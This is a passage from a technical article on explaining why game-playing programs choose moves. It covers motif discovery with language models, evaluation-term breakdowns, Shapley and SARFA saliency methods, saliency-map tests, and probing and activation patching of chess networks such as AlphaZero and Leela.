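A follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), adds a decision tree that represents the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions. The explanation then depends on what the agent tends to do as well as on how the game works. But even a tree that imitated the agent's choices perfectly would be only behaviourally faithful.

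The follow-up also collected 240 explanations of the agents' behaviour from 30 people. Most mentioned a future action that the current action would make possible, as when a player trains soldiers to attack. Psychologists call this an opportunity chain, in which A enables B and B causes C. Coplan's explanation of the mate has the same form, since 1.Bg5 does not give mate but makes 2.Bf4 work. In a later test with 90 participants, explanations that included such future actions did better than two baselines.

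### Motifs that hold after one move but not another

Coplan wrote his templates by hand, and Madumal and colleagues needed people to draw the causal graph. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, have language models propose the concepts instead. Their method, BinProp, looks for motifs that are true of the positions that arise after a better move but false of those that arise after a weaker one. Each motif is a short Python function that takes a position and returns True or False.

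BinProp first builds a general collection of motifs from 200,000 positions, half of them winning for the player to move and half losing. "Winning" here means an evaluation by Stockfish between +1.25 and +2.5 pawns, so these are clear advantages but not decided games. The discovery loop has four steps:

1. A language model proposes a motif, after seeing the current collection, feedback on recent proposals, and positions that the existing motifs fail to separate.
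2. A program runs the motif on the positions and calculates Δ, the proportion of winning positions where it is true minus the proportion of losing positions where it is true.
3. The program rejects the motif if Δ is no more than one percentage point.
4. If more than 70 per cent of the winning positions that satisfy the new motif also satisfy an existing one, the program keeps whichever has the higher Δ.

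For example, "the player to move is ahead in material" is true in 61.5 per cent of the winning positions and 5.5 per cent of the losing ones, so Δ is 56 percentage points. The loop runs for 100 steps and produced between 11 and 44 motifs with each of eight language models.

To explain a particular move, BinProp checks each motif on four positions that follow the better move and four that follow the weaker one. A motif's fit is either the percentage of the first four positions in which it is true or the percentage of the other four in which it is false, whichever is lower. BinProp ranks motifs by Δ × fit, so a generally important motif can outrank one that fits these positions better. For instance, a motif with a Δ of 0.56 and a fit of 50 per cent scores 0.28, while one with a Δ of 0.10 and a perfect fit scores 0.10.

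A language model then turns the chosen motifs into sentences. In a game between Carlsen and Erigaisi, one motif was true because White had more pieces bearing on the enemy king. The program recorded which part of the motif's function had returned True and which facts it had used, including that White's bishop on d3 attacked g6 and h7. Other code then checks the sentences against the board. The text therefore closely follows the computation in the motif's function, but that function is not part of Stockfish.

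### Nearby negatives and the lowest of three accuracies

Almost any two groups of positions differ, and most of the differences are irrelevant. In one of Press and Golubev's examples, "Black has a pawn on d6" separates the positions after the better move from those after the weaker one, but does little to explain why either side is better. To detect such motifs, they generate nearby negatives, which look much like the good positions but lack the advantage. They follow a good continuation, have the player with the advantage make a weaker move near the end, and keep the resulting position if the advantage has gone. In the example, Black still has a pawn on d6 in the nearby negative, so the motif doesn't separate it from the good positions.

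Their test uses 100 starting positions from master games. The best move in each preserves an advantage of 0.75 to 1.25 pawns, while the alternative is at least 0.75 pawns worse. For each start, they test a motif on 24 positions that the language model has not seen:

- eight after the better move, where the motif should be true
- eight after the weaker move, where it should be false
- eight nearby negatives, where it should also be false

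A motif's score is the lowest of its three accuracies. A motif that correctly classifies every position in the first two groups but only two of the eight nearby negatives scores 25 per cent, and one that is true of every position scores zero.

Press and Golubev leave out forced mates because they consider the engine's mating line an explanation in itself. Coplan's mate in four is a counterexample. Its moves prove that White wins, but a player can follow all of them without understanding why the bishop first goes to g5.

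The table gives the language models' average scores when they proposed up to three motifs directly from the eight example positions and when they used BinProp. The intervals are for the gain, in percentage points.

| Language model | Direct proposals | BinProp | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3.1% | 29.6% | 22.0 to 31.1 |
| Opus 5 | 4.9% | 29.1% | 21.0 to 27.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.5% | 25.4% | 13.2 to 20.6 |
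| GLM-5.2 | 5.1% | 23.3% | 14.7 to 21.8 |
| Kimi-K3 | 7.9% | 21.6% | 8.9 to 18.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17.3% | 21.4% | −0.4 to 8.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.2% | 20.5% | 10.5 to 18.4 |
| Qwen3.5 | 10.2% | 17.4% | 4.0 to 10.3 |

All eight averages rose, though DeepSeek's gain might be due to chance. Many of the directly proposed motifs were superficial. One from Opus 5 required only that each side have a queen and at least one rook, which was also true of every nearby negative, so it scored zero.

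Every score in the table is lower than random guessing would average. A function that tossed a fair coin for each position would be right about half the time in each group, and the lowest of three such accuracies, with eight positions in each group, would average about 35 per cent. Real motifs can do worse because they often give the same answer for every position that comes from one starting point, which makes at least one group entirely wrong. Some of BinProp's gain could therefore come from motifs whose answers vary more from position to position, whether or not they track the advantage.

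Other results suggest that the motifs do contain chess knowledge. Each motif is more common in winning than in losing positions. Press and Golubev also built simple evaluation functions from sets of ten motifs and checked how often each function ranked two continuations in the same order as Stockfish. Functions built from sets with higher average scores matched Stockfish's ranking more often, with a correlation of 0.66.

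It is less clear whether the feedback in the discovery loop caused the gains. In shorter runs, three of the four best models scored higher when they proposed each motif independently, without feedback or earlier proposals. Fable 5, for example, scored 16.0 per cent this way and 10.5 per cent with the full loop. Each condition had only one run, so these results are uncertain too. Checking motifs against the example positions made a much clearer difference. When BinProp ranked motifs by Δ alone, Qwen3.5 scored 17.8 per cent with this check and 1.6 per cent without it.

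The method also raised the scores of all eight models in Go and in shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. In draughts it raised the scores of seven models, but Fable 5's score fell from 35.5 to 24.1 per cent.

### The titled players' choices

Fifteen titled players, most of them FIDE Masters, compared BinProp's explanations with the directly proposed ones. Each question showed two positions and two explanations from the same language model. The players chose the explanation that better showed why a position favoured White or Black, without knowing which method had produced it. They preferred BinProp's explanation in 59.9 per cent of 232 choices, with a 95 per cent interval from 48.5 to 70.9. The interval includes 50 per cent, so the study does not establish a preference.

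The players chose the explanation with the higher score 60.8 per cent of the time, but the interval for that figure also includes 50 per cent. Two players who answered the same question made the same choice only 63 per cent of the time. On questions where all the players agreed, they preferred BinProp in 74.6 per cent of choices, but there were only 71 such choices, and the interval runs from 48.4 to 94.7 per cent. The players did not see how Stockfish had chosen its moves, so even a clear preference would only have been evidence that experts find BinProp's explanations plausible and perhaps correct about the positions.

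### What BinProp can and cannot say about the engine

Press and Golubev write that their score measures how well ideas distinguish good positions from bad ones, "not whether they reproduce the engine's internal reasoning". Stockfish supplies the continuations and evaluations, but the language models that propose the motifs do not use its internal computations. BinProp would give the same explanation if another program chose the same move, as long as BinProp used the same continuations.

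On the famous move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo made a play that its developers estimated a human would choose only once in 10,000 times. Press and Golubev compare the move with three alternatives and report three motifs that are true after AlphaGo's move but not after the others. A different program, KataGo, supplied the alternatives and evaluations. The motifs may help a Go player understand the move, but AlphaGo's search and networks had no part in producing them.

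Even as an explanation of the game, a motif is only associated with the advantage. Suppose a passed pawn appears in most continuations after the better move and few after the weaker one. White's advantage might come from the pawn, or from an exposed black king that happens to appear in the same continuations. Nearby negatives make such a coincidence less likely but don't rule it out, because a weaker move near the end of a line can change several features at once. A more direct test is to remove only the pawn and run the engine again.

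## Which features of the position did the choice depend on?

If an engine stops playing a move once someone removes White's passed pawn, the choice depended on the pawn or on something that disappeared with it. A cleaner test is possible in programs whose evaluation is a sum of named terms, one of which scores passed pawns. A programmer can see how much that term contributed, or switch it off without changing the position.

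### Reading the difference between two moves

With fixed weights, the difference between the evaluations of two positions s and t is

h(s) − h(t) = c₁·(f₁(s) − f₁(t)) + … + cₙ·(fₙ(s) − fₙ(t))

It divides exactly into one part for each feature. For A and C in the small tree, s and t are the positions at the ends of the two lines, after a1 and c1, which score +0.6 and +0.4. Suppose those scores break down as follows:

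| Term | After a1 | After c1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| King safety | +0.4 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| Freedom of movement | +0.2 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Pawn structure | 0.0 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Total | +0.6 | +0.4 | +0.2 |

The program preferred A to C mainly because A leaves its king safer. Without the king safety term, C would lead A by +0.3 to +0.2. Removing either of the other terms alone would still leave A ahead. A programmer can check this by setting the weight of king safety to zero and searching again. A new search is needed because the change affects the score of every leaf, so the best lines may end at different leaves.

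The largest term is not always worth mentioning. If the program were a rook ahead whichever move it chose, material would add +5.0 to both scores and leave the difference between them unchanged.

An early system of this kind played backgammon, a race between two sets of pieces in which dice limit the moves. On 15 July 1979, Hans Berliner's program beat the world champion in a match to seven points. Berliner (1980), in *Backgammon AI*, calls this the first time a machine had beaten a world champion in a recognised intellectual activity. A later system, QBKG, produced critical analyses of possible moves. Berliner and Ackley (1982), in *The QBKG System*, describe its knowledge as hierarchical and "non-discrete", meaning that it uses quantities that vary by degrees.

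When features are scored on continuous scales, two moves differ slightly in almost every respect, and the program has to select which differences to mention. A hierarchy of features lets it compare the moves from the top down. Suppose one move scores 10 points more than another, with 9 of them from safety and 1 from the race. The program can ignore the race and look at the items that make up safety. If 8 of the 9 points come from one exposed piece, it can mention that piece. If a dozen small items share the points evenly, "this move is safer" is probably the best summary. The programmer has to choose the cut-offs, including how many points count as "much safer", and these choices affect the explanation but not the move.

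Fixed weights also ignore context, which another article in *Backgammon AI* lists among the problems the developers ran into. For example, a wall of pieces is valuable while enemy pieces are stuck behind it and worth little once they have escaped. The weight of the wall should therefore depend on the position. If a feature has weight c and value f in one position, and c′ and f′ in the other, its contribution to the difference is

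cf − c′f′ = ½(c + c′)(f − f′) + ½(f + f′)(c − c′)

The first part comes from the change in the feature, and the second from the change in its importance. An explanation that mentioned only the wall would be confusing if both moves kept the wall intact but one let the enemy pieces out.

*Search and Knowledge for Human and Machine Problem Solving* (Guid, 2010), a doctoral thesis from Ljubljana, describes a chess annotator that combines an engine's search with a rule-based expert system to comment on the good and bad characteristics of moves. Guid also developed a way to define complex chess patterns for the annotator with the help of machine learning. These patterns can make the comments more instructive, but like BinProp's motifs, they may have had no part in the engine's choice.

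Guid also argues that evaluations from searches of different depths are not directly comparable. If an engine has searched one move to 20 plies and another to 12, part of the difference in their scores may come from the extra depth. An annotator could easily mistake that part for an advantage on the board.

### Dividing the score among the pieces

Stockfish's present evaluation is a neural network and has no named terms to read. One can still treat it as a black box, change the position and see how the score responds. The Shapley value, which earlier divided the credit for rejecting B between b2 and b3, can also divide an evaluation among the pieces on the board. Spinnato (2025), in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, removes pieces in many combinations and has Stockfish score what remains. The value of piece i is

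φᵢ = Σ [ |S|!·(n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of pieces other than i and the kings, which always stay on the board. Here n is the number of pieces besides the kings, and f(S) is White's chance of winning when only the kings and the pieces in S are present. As before, the result is the average amount that piece i adds, taken over all possible orders of adding the pieces.

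Spinnato converts an engine score of s centipawns into a winning chance with the formula

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.00368·s))

A lead of one pawn then gives White a 59 per cent chance. A position with only the two kings is a draw, which counts as 50 per cent, so the values of all the pieces add up to White's chance in the full position minus 50 percentage points.

In the simplest example, White has a king on f3 and rooks on e3 and e4, Black has a king on c7 and a queen on c6, and it is White's turn. Spinnato gives White's chances for all eight combinations of pieces:

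| Pieces besides the kings | White's chance |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| Rook on e3 | 98.0% |
| Rook on e4 | 98.3% |
| Both rooks | 99.7% |
| Queen | 1.7% |
| Queen and rook on e3 | 28.3% |
| Queen and rook on e4 | 27.7% |
| Queen and both rooks | 50.0% |

The rook on e4 adds 48.3 points to the bare kings, 1.7 to the other rook, 26.0 to the queen, and 21.7 to the queen and the other rook together. The formula gives the first and last of these a weight of 1/3 and the other two a weight of 1/6:

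(48.3 + 21.7)/3 + (1.7 + 26.0)/6 ≈ 28

The other rook also gets 28 points, and the queen gets −56. They add up to zero, as they should in an even position.

Removing the rook on e4 from the actual position loses White 21.7 points, not 28. Spinnato warns about this difference, which arises because each value is an average over many boards. The values therefore do not predict the effect of removing a piece from one particular board. Spinnato recommends using them for teaching. For example, in one position that is lost for White, White's pawn on f4 gets a value in Black's favour because it prevents checkmates that White would have in several of the altered positions.

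The procedure also affects the values. Stockfish gets five seconds for the original position and a tenth of a second for each altered one, so by Guid's argument the scores may not be comparable. If an altered position is illegal, Spinnato gives the turn to the other side, and if it is still illegal, he counts it as a draw. The number of combinations doubles with each additional piece, so he puts the practical limit at about 14 pieces besides the kings, or 16,384 combinations. The starting position would have more than a billion.

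Even exact values would explain the evaluation of a position rather than the choice of a move. One could replace f(S) with the difference between two moves' scores on each altered board, but many of those boards would make one of the moves illegal.

### Which pieces mattered to this move?

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, made an early attempt to explain the choice itself. Their method, SARFA (specific and relevant feature attribution), removes one piece at a time and rescores every move that is legal both with and without that piece. They worked with Stockfish 10, which still had a hand-made evaluation, but the method uses only the scores of the moves. The result is a saliency map, a picture of the board in which colour shows how much each piece matters.

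Let Q(s, a) be the score of move a in position s, let â be the move the program chose, and let s′ be the position without the piece. SARFA first turns the scores into proportions:

P(s, â) = exp Q(s, â) / Σ exp Q(s, a)

The specificity term is the fall in this proportion, Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â). If a piece helps every move equally, removing it leaves the proportions unchanged, so Δp is zero.

For relevance, SARFA leaves out the chosen move and calculates the proportions of the others. It measures how far these shift when the piece disappears, using a standard measure called the Kullback-Leibler divergence, D, which is zero if nothing shifts. The two terms then combine as a harmonic mean:

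K = 1 / (1 + D)

saliency = 2·K·Δp / (K + Δp)

The harmonic mean is low if either term is low. Suppose a program has three moves, X, Y and Z, with scores of +2.0, +1.0 and +0.5, and plays X. Removing three different pieces might give:

| Role of the piece removed | New scores of X, Y and Z | Δp | K | Saliency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps every move equally | +1.0, 0.0, −0.5 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
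| Makes X work | 0.0, +1.0, +0.5 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Stops Y from working | +2.0, +3.0, +0.5 | 0.37 | 0.80 | 0.51 |

Two earlier methods, by Greydanus and colleagues and by Iyer and colleagues, measure changes in the value of the position, in all the move probabilities together, or in the score of the chosen move. They can therefore mark a piece as important even if it has no specific bearing on the chosen move. In Puri and colleagues' main example, White's bishop moves to b6 and traps Black's queen and a rook. The earlier methods highlight White's queen, which plays no part in the trap, but Puri and colleagues' method, SARFA, does not.

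The third row shows a problem with the relevance term. Puri and colleagues want it to lower the saliency of pieces whose removal only improves other moves, such as a black pawn in their example that makes a different bishop move less attractive. But the program would have played Y without the third piece in the table, so that piece is a cause of its playing X rather than Y, and an answer to "Why not Y?" needs to mention it. The relevance term lowers the piece's saliency, though only from 0.55 to 0.51 here. The result also depends on the unit of the scores. If Q were in centipawns, almost every proportion would be very close to 0 or 1.

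Puri and colleagues tested SARFA on 100 chess puzzles in which three experts had marked the pieces that mattered for the correct move. Given a random important piece and a random unimportant one, SARFA ranks the important one higher about 92 per cent of the time. The figure stayed the same when the researchers first removed a random piece that the experts, or SARFA, had rated unimportant.

They also gave 15 puzzles to 40 club players, who solved 72.4 per cent with SARFA's maps, 56.7 per cent with no map, 40.8 per cent with the maps of Greydanus and colleagues, and 24.6 per cent with those of Iyer and colleagues. A bad map therefore seems to be worse than none. The article's text contradicts these figures by describing the maps of Iyer and colleagues as marginally better than no map.

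These results are evidence that the maps are plausible and useful, but much weaker evidence that they are faithful, because the experts knew nothing about Stockfish's search.

SARFA also misses some causes because it removes pieces one at a time. As with b2 and b3, if either of two knights is enough to make a move work, removing only one changes little, so both get low saliency. Shapley values avoid this by removing groups. Neither method can show that an empty square mattered, such as a square on an open file that a rook needs. Puri and colleagues acknowledge both limits and suggest adding pieces to test empty squares.

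### Removing a piece changes the whole tree

In Spinnato's example, the rook on e4 stands between the black queen and the white king, so removing it puts White in check. The 21.7 points that White loses therefore reflect the exposed king as well as the missing rook. If it were Black's turn, the altered position would be illegal, because White's king would already be in check.

Most removals have side effects of this kind. They open lines, leave squares unguarded and allow new moves for both players, so the engine searches a different tree from the first ply. For this reason, *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (Hammersborg and Strümke, 2023) rejects methods that alter the position as unsuitable for chess. Neural networks add another difficulty. They learn from positions that arise in games, and an altered position may be unlike any of these, so a network's output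 may reflect its lack of relevant training more than the role of the removed piece.

Hammersborg and Strümke hide pieces from a network. They train a copy of an existing chess network to predict the original's move probabilities. A second network, the masker, sets the probability that each piece is shown to the copy. Training rewards the two networks for matching the original and penalises them for showing too many pieces. If the masker always hides a piece, the copy cannot have read that piece from the board. This guarantee applies only to the copy, because the original network received the whole board and may have used any of it.

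A hidden piece may still matter. In one puzzle with a mate in one, the masker gave low importance to the king that had to be mated. Hammersborg and Strümke suspect that the copy could infer where the king was, because the king and a rook stood in a common arrangement. When they moved the king to a less usual square, its importance rose. In another puzzle, the masker gave very low importance to the bishop that had to make the winning move, and the copy apparently failed to find the move. Hammersborg and Strümke concede that the training may teach the networks to obscure information rather than remove it. The masker sees the whole board, so even its choice of what to hide could give the copy information.

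### Testing saliency maps by changing the game

A saliency map shows where a change affects the output, but people usually draw larger conclusions from it. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found 46 claims based on saliency maps in 11 papers about programs that play Atari video games. Forty of them were proposed explanations of the program's behaviour, and only three came with more direct experimental evidence.

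To test such claims, Atrey and colleagues used a version of the Atari games in which a researcher can change the state of the game and have the software draw the new screen. They distinguish three kinds of change:

- A distortion alters the picture without altering the game, as when someone blurs part of the screen. Most saliency methods for video games do this.
- A semantics-preserving change alters the game but keeps the feature of interest, such as a mirror image of the whole scene.
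- A "fat-hand" change alters the feature of interest along with other things that matter. Removing a chess piece usually belongs here.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Atrey and colleagues tested a popular explanation of how programs play it, which is that they learn to dig a tunnel through the bricks and aim the ball at it. Saliency maps often highlight the tunnel. Its saliency fell when the researchers moved the bricks and tunnel left, rose when they moved them right, and also changed when they reflected the scene. The program's response depended on where the tunnel was, which the explanation did not predict.

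In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the saliency maps often highlighted the score at the edge of the screen. Atrey and colleagues froze the displayed score, counted it down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. The program then earned fewer points, usually because it died earlier, which confirmed that the displayed score affected its play. But the score's saliency stayed much the same under all four changes, even though they harmed the program's play to different degrees, so the maps could not show how the program used the score.

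Enemies in Amidar seemed to become more salient as they approached the player. When Atrey and colleagues measured this, they found at best a very weak relation, and moving the enemies closer or further away had almost no effect on their salience. They concluded that saliency maps are good for suggesting hypotheses, which experiments must then test. Their own experiments cover two games and one kind of agent, which does no search, so they do not show how often a saliency map of a chess position would mislead.

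Pálsson (2024), in *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents*, a doctoral thesis from Reykjavík, tested saliency maps on a board game, Breakthrough. (The thesis also covers chess and Sudoku, but uses chess for probes on a network's activations and Sudoku for solutions that people can follow.) In Breakthrough, a position usually stays legal when someone removes a piece. Pálsson trained a program in the style of AlphaZero and ran four tests on maps of its value estimate:

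- He removed the piece with the highest or the lowest saliency and let the program play on against itself. A good map should pick out pieces whose loss changes the win rate a lot or very little.
- Starting from slightly better positions, he removed the player's least salient pieces one after another. The best map is the one that keeps the win rate high for longest.
- He removed nothing, but checked whether the map highlighted the piece that would win the race four plies later.
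- He trained a second model to predict a piece's saliency from simple facts about it. The row the piece had reached mattered most.

Pálsson reports that methods using the network's internals had shortcomings compared with methods that only change the input and observe the output. The first two tests may exaggerate these shortcomings, because they remove pieces, and some methods of the second type also calculate saliency by removing pieces. The third test avoids that problem, but it assumes that the program valued the position because of the piece that eventually won, and the program could have valued it for another reason.

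### Positions in which the program would have played another move

A saliency map gives each piece a number but does not describe any alternative. A counterfactual position does: "If the black knight had been on c6, the program would have played B." For video games, Atrey and colleagues mention a 2019 method by Olson and colleagues, in which a generative network produces screens that would make the agent act differently. In a board game, a program can simply list altered positions and search each one. Let M(x) be the move the program plays in position x, R the set of acceptable positions, and d a measure of how far apart two positions are. The task is then to find

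the x′ in R with the smallest d(x, x′) for which M(x′) = B

The simplest choice for d is the number of pieces that differ. With 20 pieces besides the kings, 42 squares are empty. Each piece can disappear or move to any of those squares, which gives at most 860 altered positions. At a tenth of a second each, searching them takes less than a minute and a half. Changing two pieces at once gives about 340,000 positions, which take more than nine hours to search. d could also be, for example, the number of moves a piece would need to reach its new square. Baron's example of the bank shows that whoever chooses the measure can determine which causes appear in the explanation.

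The set R can be more or less strict. At the least, a position should be legal, with one king on each side and the player who is not to move not in check. A stricter rule requires that the position could have arisen in some game. The strictest requires that it could have arisen in this game if one player had recently made a different move. Suppose Black has just moved a knight from b8 to d7 and could have moved it to c6. Putting the knight on c6 changes the location of one piece, keeps the same player to move, and gives a position that Black could have chosen. But changing the last move cannot remove a weakness that has been on the board for twenty moves.

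The strictest rule has another advantage for networks such as Leela's. The networks Hammersborg and Strümke used take the seven previous positions as input along with the current one, so they may give different answers for the same board after different moves. If only Black's last move is changed, the seven earlier positions are ones that occurred in the game. If the experimenter simply puts a piece on another square, they have to invent earlier positions, which could themselves change the network's move.

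The condition M(x′) = B can also be too strict. Moving the knight might allow a new move, D, that is better than both A and B. The program would then play D, which doesn't explain why it originally chose A over B. To explain that, one should check whether B scores higher than A in the changed position, using the same search settings as before.

A single altered position doesn't identify the feature that made the difference. If removing White's passed pawn changes the move, the cause might be the loss of a pawn, the newly opened file or the lost chance of a queen. One can separate these possibilities by removing the pawn, moving it to a file where enemy pawns can stop it, and adding an enemy pawn that blocks its path, in separate tests. Each change has different side effects, so if the program abandons its move in all three cases but keeps it when White loses some other pawn instead, its choice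 probably depended on the pawn being passed.

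## Can interventions inside a neural network show why it preferred a move?

Changing the position can show that a program's choice depended on a passed pawn, but not how the pawn led it to choose the move. To study this in a neural network, researchers can record and overwrite its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, but they first have to work out what those numbers represent.

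### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is a small model that a researcher trains to predict some fact from a network's activations. To build one for passed pawns, the researcher records the activations for thousands of positions, labels each position by whether White has a passed pawn, and trains the probe on most of them. If the probe is accurate on the rest, the activations contain information about passed pawns.

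A probe's success doesn't show that the network uses the information. The input contains the whole board, so a powerful enough probe could work out almost any fact about the position by itself. Researchers therefore keep their probes simple and compare them with probes trained on the raw input or on a network with random weights. Even with these controls, a fact that a probe can read may have no effect on the move.

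To find out whether particular activations affect a network's preference for a move, a researcher must change them and see what the network then outputs. Ablation sets them to zero. Activation patching replaces them with the values they take when the network processes a different position, which makes it an interchange intervention, as used in causal abstraction. Ablation can disrupt the output for reasons unrelated to the information removed, because the network may never produce a zero at that point. Patching reduces this risk by using values that the network does produce there.

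### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) used probes to look for human chess concepts in a network trained without human games. Many of the concepts came from chess engines' evaluation functions, in a form that a computer can calculate. They ranged from whether there is a passed pawn, through how mobile the pieces are, to a full evaluation of the position. The probes were linear, so they could only multiply activations by fixed weights and add up the results.

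McGrath and colleagues tested for each concept at every stage of the network and at many points in its training. Probes recovered many of the concepts more accurately from the activations than from the input, so the network had computed something related to them. Many concepts appeared at about the same point early in training, when the program's choice of moves was also changing fast. A second training run gave similar results. The match with the human concepts was incomplete, though, and AlphaZero's versions may differ.

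They also tried to predict the network's value estimate from the concepts. Early in training, material was the main predictor. King safety and mobility became important relatively late.

McGrath and colleagues warn that their probes measure correlation, not causation. King safety might predict the trained network's value estimate because the network uses it, or because the network uses something else that usually comes with a safe king. The probes alone therefore don't show that the network prefers a move because it makes the king safer.

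### Looking ahead without a search

Leela Chess Zero's network reaches a rating of over 2600 on the chess website Lichess without search. It might do so by recognising patterns on the board or by working out future moves internally. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of future moves inside a version of the network with 15 layers and 109 million parameters.

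This network is a transformer, the design that most language models use. A language model processes text as a sequence of word fragments, and Leela's network processes the board as a sequence of 64 squares, each with its own activations in every layer. Squares exchange information through attention heads. Each head has a table of 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, which set how much information each square takes from each of the others. The network has 360 heads, 24 in each layer.

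To find positions that are hard to judge at a glance, Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a known best line of at least three plies. They discarded the puzzles that a smaller, weaker network could solve. They then kept only those that Leela's network solved, because they wouldn't know which line to look for if it failed. About 22,500 remained. In 83 per cent of these, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece, compared with 47 per cent of the original puzzles.

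In one of the puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn has to capture it, and a white rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its activations on h4 should affect its preference for the knight move, even though no piece moves to h4 until the third ply.

To test this by patching, Jenner and colleagues needed a second, "corrupted" position that was almost the same but had a different best move. They generated many small random changes, such as adding or removing one piece. They chose those that strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's, because a simple pattern on the board would probably have affected both. They then ran Leela's network on the original position, replaced the activations of one square in one layer with those from the corrupted position, and let the run continue.

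They measured the result by the log odds of the correct move,

log odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the probability that the network gives the move. Patching the landing square of the third ply in layer 10 reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would turn a probability of 50 per cent into 13 per cent. In the same layer, they also took the largest effect in each puzzle from any square other than the changed one and the landing squares of the first and third plies. That averaged only 0.55, even though it was the maximum over 61 squares.

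The square where patching has the most effect changes from layer to layer. In the knight puzzle, it is h6 in the early layers, where the corrupted position differs from the original. In the middle layers it is h4, and in the late layers it is g6, where the knight lands. The square where the opponent's reply lands has no comparable effect of its own. Jenner and colleagues are unsure why, but point out that suppressing the opponent's best reply would not make the first move look worse.

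Some mechanism must bring the information from h4 to g6. When they patched one attention head at a time, head 12 in layer 12 had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8 per cent of the puzzles, the largest of its 4,096 attention weights was the one that controls how much information passes from the third ply's landing square to the first move's. Setting that one weight to zero reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of the puzzles, though the effect was smaller in most. It had a much larger effect than setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together. The network has about 1.5 million such weights, so this is a very specific result.

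Other heads have weights that resemble the legal moves of one type of piece. Jenner and colleagues counted 22 heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third ply is a rook move, the rook heads might compute what the rook would do from its new square. The researchers tested this on puzzles that continue past the third ply. In the heads for the type of piece moved on that ply, they blocked information from flowing out of the piece's new square. The log odds of the best move fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of these puzzles. Blocking information in the heads for other pieces, or from a random square, had little effect.

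Lastly, they trained a probe to find where the third ply lands. It has the same form as the calculation of an attention weight. For each square y it computes, up to a constant,

score(y) = (U·h(y)) · (V·h(a))

where a is the landing square of the first move, h gives the activations of a square, and U and V are tables of numbers that the probe learns. The square with the highest score is the probe's answer. After layer 12 it was right in 92 per cent of the puzzles, compared with 15 per cent for a probe trained on a randomly set copy of the network. By itself, this would show only that the third ply can be read from the activations, but the patching shows that the network also uses information from the square where it lands.

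Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that they did not work out exactly how the network looks ahead and that they tested for only one line of play per position. They also chose unusually complex positions, so they cannot say how much look-ahead matters in ordinary ones.

### Calculation or a long pattern?

A forum post, *Evidence against learned search in a chess-playing neural network* (2024), accepts these results but suggests that the network may instead have memorised patterns that span several moves. A pattern for the knight sacrifice would have to include the condition that a rook can reach h4, so it would also make the activations on h4 important. Unlike such a pattern, which has to be learned from many examples, a general procedure for looking ahead should work in unfamiliar positions.

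The post tests this with composed chess problems, which don't look like positions from games. After strict filtering, 1,895 problems with exactly one winning move remained, and the network found the first move in slightly more than half of them. If it had calculated the checkmate, its value estimate should have been close to a certain win. Yet its average estimated winning chance was only about 40 per cent for the mates it solved, regardless of their length, and about 30 per cent for those it didn't solve. The network also solved longer mates more often than shorter ones, which would be odd if it were calculating them.

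Jenner replied in the comments that these problems may be too hard, and that the network may often have picked the right first move because it looked natural. His team had removed such cases by discarding puzzles that the weaker network could solve. He also thought it plausible that look-ahead contributes only a small part of Leela's strength, and expected most of the network's parameters to store patterns. The post concedes that its results fit a mixture of look-ahead and stored patterns.

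This disagreement matters less for explaining one particular move, because under either account, information stored on h4 helps cause the preference for the knight move. The accounts lead to different predictions for other positions. If the network has learned a pattern, the explanation "it prefers the knight move because the rook can then give mate" may fail when the same idea appears in an unusual setting.

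### More distant moves and alternative lines

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, continued the experiments on the same network. In most types of longer puzzle, patching the landing square of the fifth ply also changed the network's preference. A probe predicted the seventh ply with low accuracy, but still more accurately than a probe trained on a random network.

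Cruz sorted the puzzles by which plies share a landing square, and the results depended heavily on the type. Head 12 in layer 12 was the most important head when the first two plies landed on the same square and the third landed elsewhere, as in the knight puzzle. When all three landed on different squares, patching any single head had little effect. Head 12 also mattered more when the line ended in checkmate, while another head in the same layer seemed to matter more when it didn't. Most of the puzzles that Jenner and colleagues used were of the first type, so their averages describe sacrifices better than tactics in general.

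The network can also represent more than one line. Cruz found 609 puzzles with two roughly equally good first moves, where the network gave each move a probability of about one half. Patching the landing square of one line's first move raised the odds of the other line's first move. Patching the square of one line's third ply often did the same, so the network's choice between the two moves depended partly on what each would lead to.

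This comes closer than the original experiments to answering "Why A rather than B?" Log odds compare a move with all the others together, so a fall in A's log odds doesn't show which other move became more likely. Cruz still could not determine whether the network plans or matches sophisticated patterns.

### A head that seemed to detect forks

Ablating a component can show that it matters for a move without showing what it does. A series of forum posts on Maia-3, a recent version of the Maia network that imitates human players, illustrates how easily one can misinterpret such a result. In the first post, *When does a chess transformer see a knight fork* (Litman, 2026), Litman looked for the place where the smallest version of the network recognises a fork, a move that attacks two pieces at once. He collected 500 positions from human games in which a knight attacks the enemy king and queen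 from a square where the opponent cannot immediately capture it.

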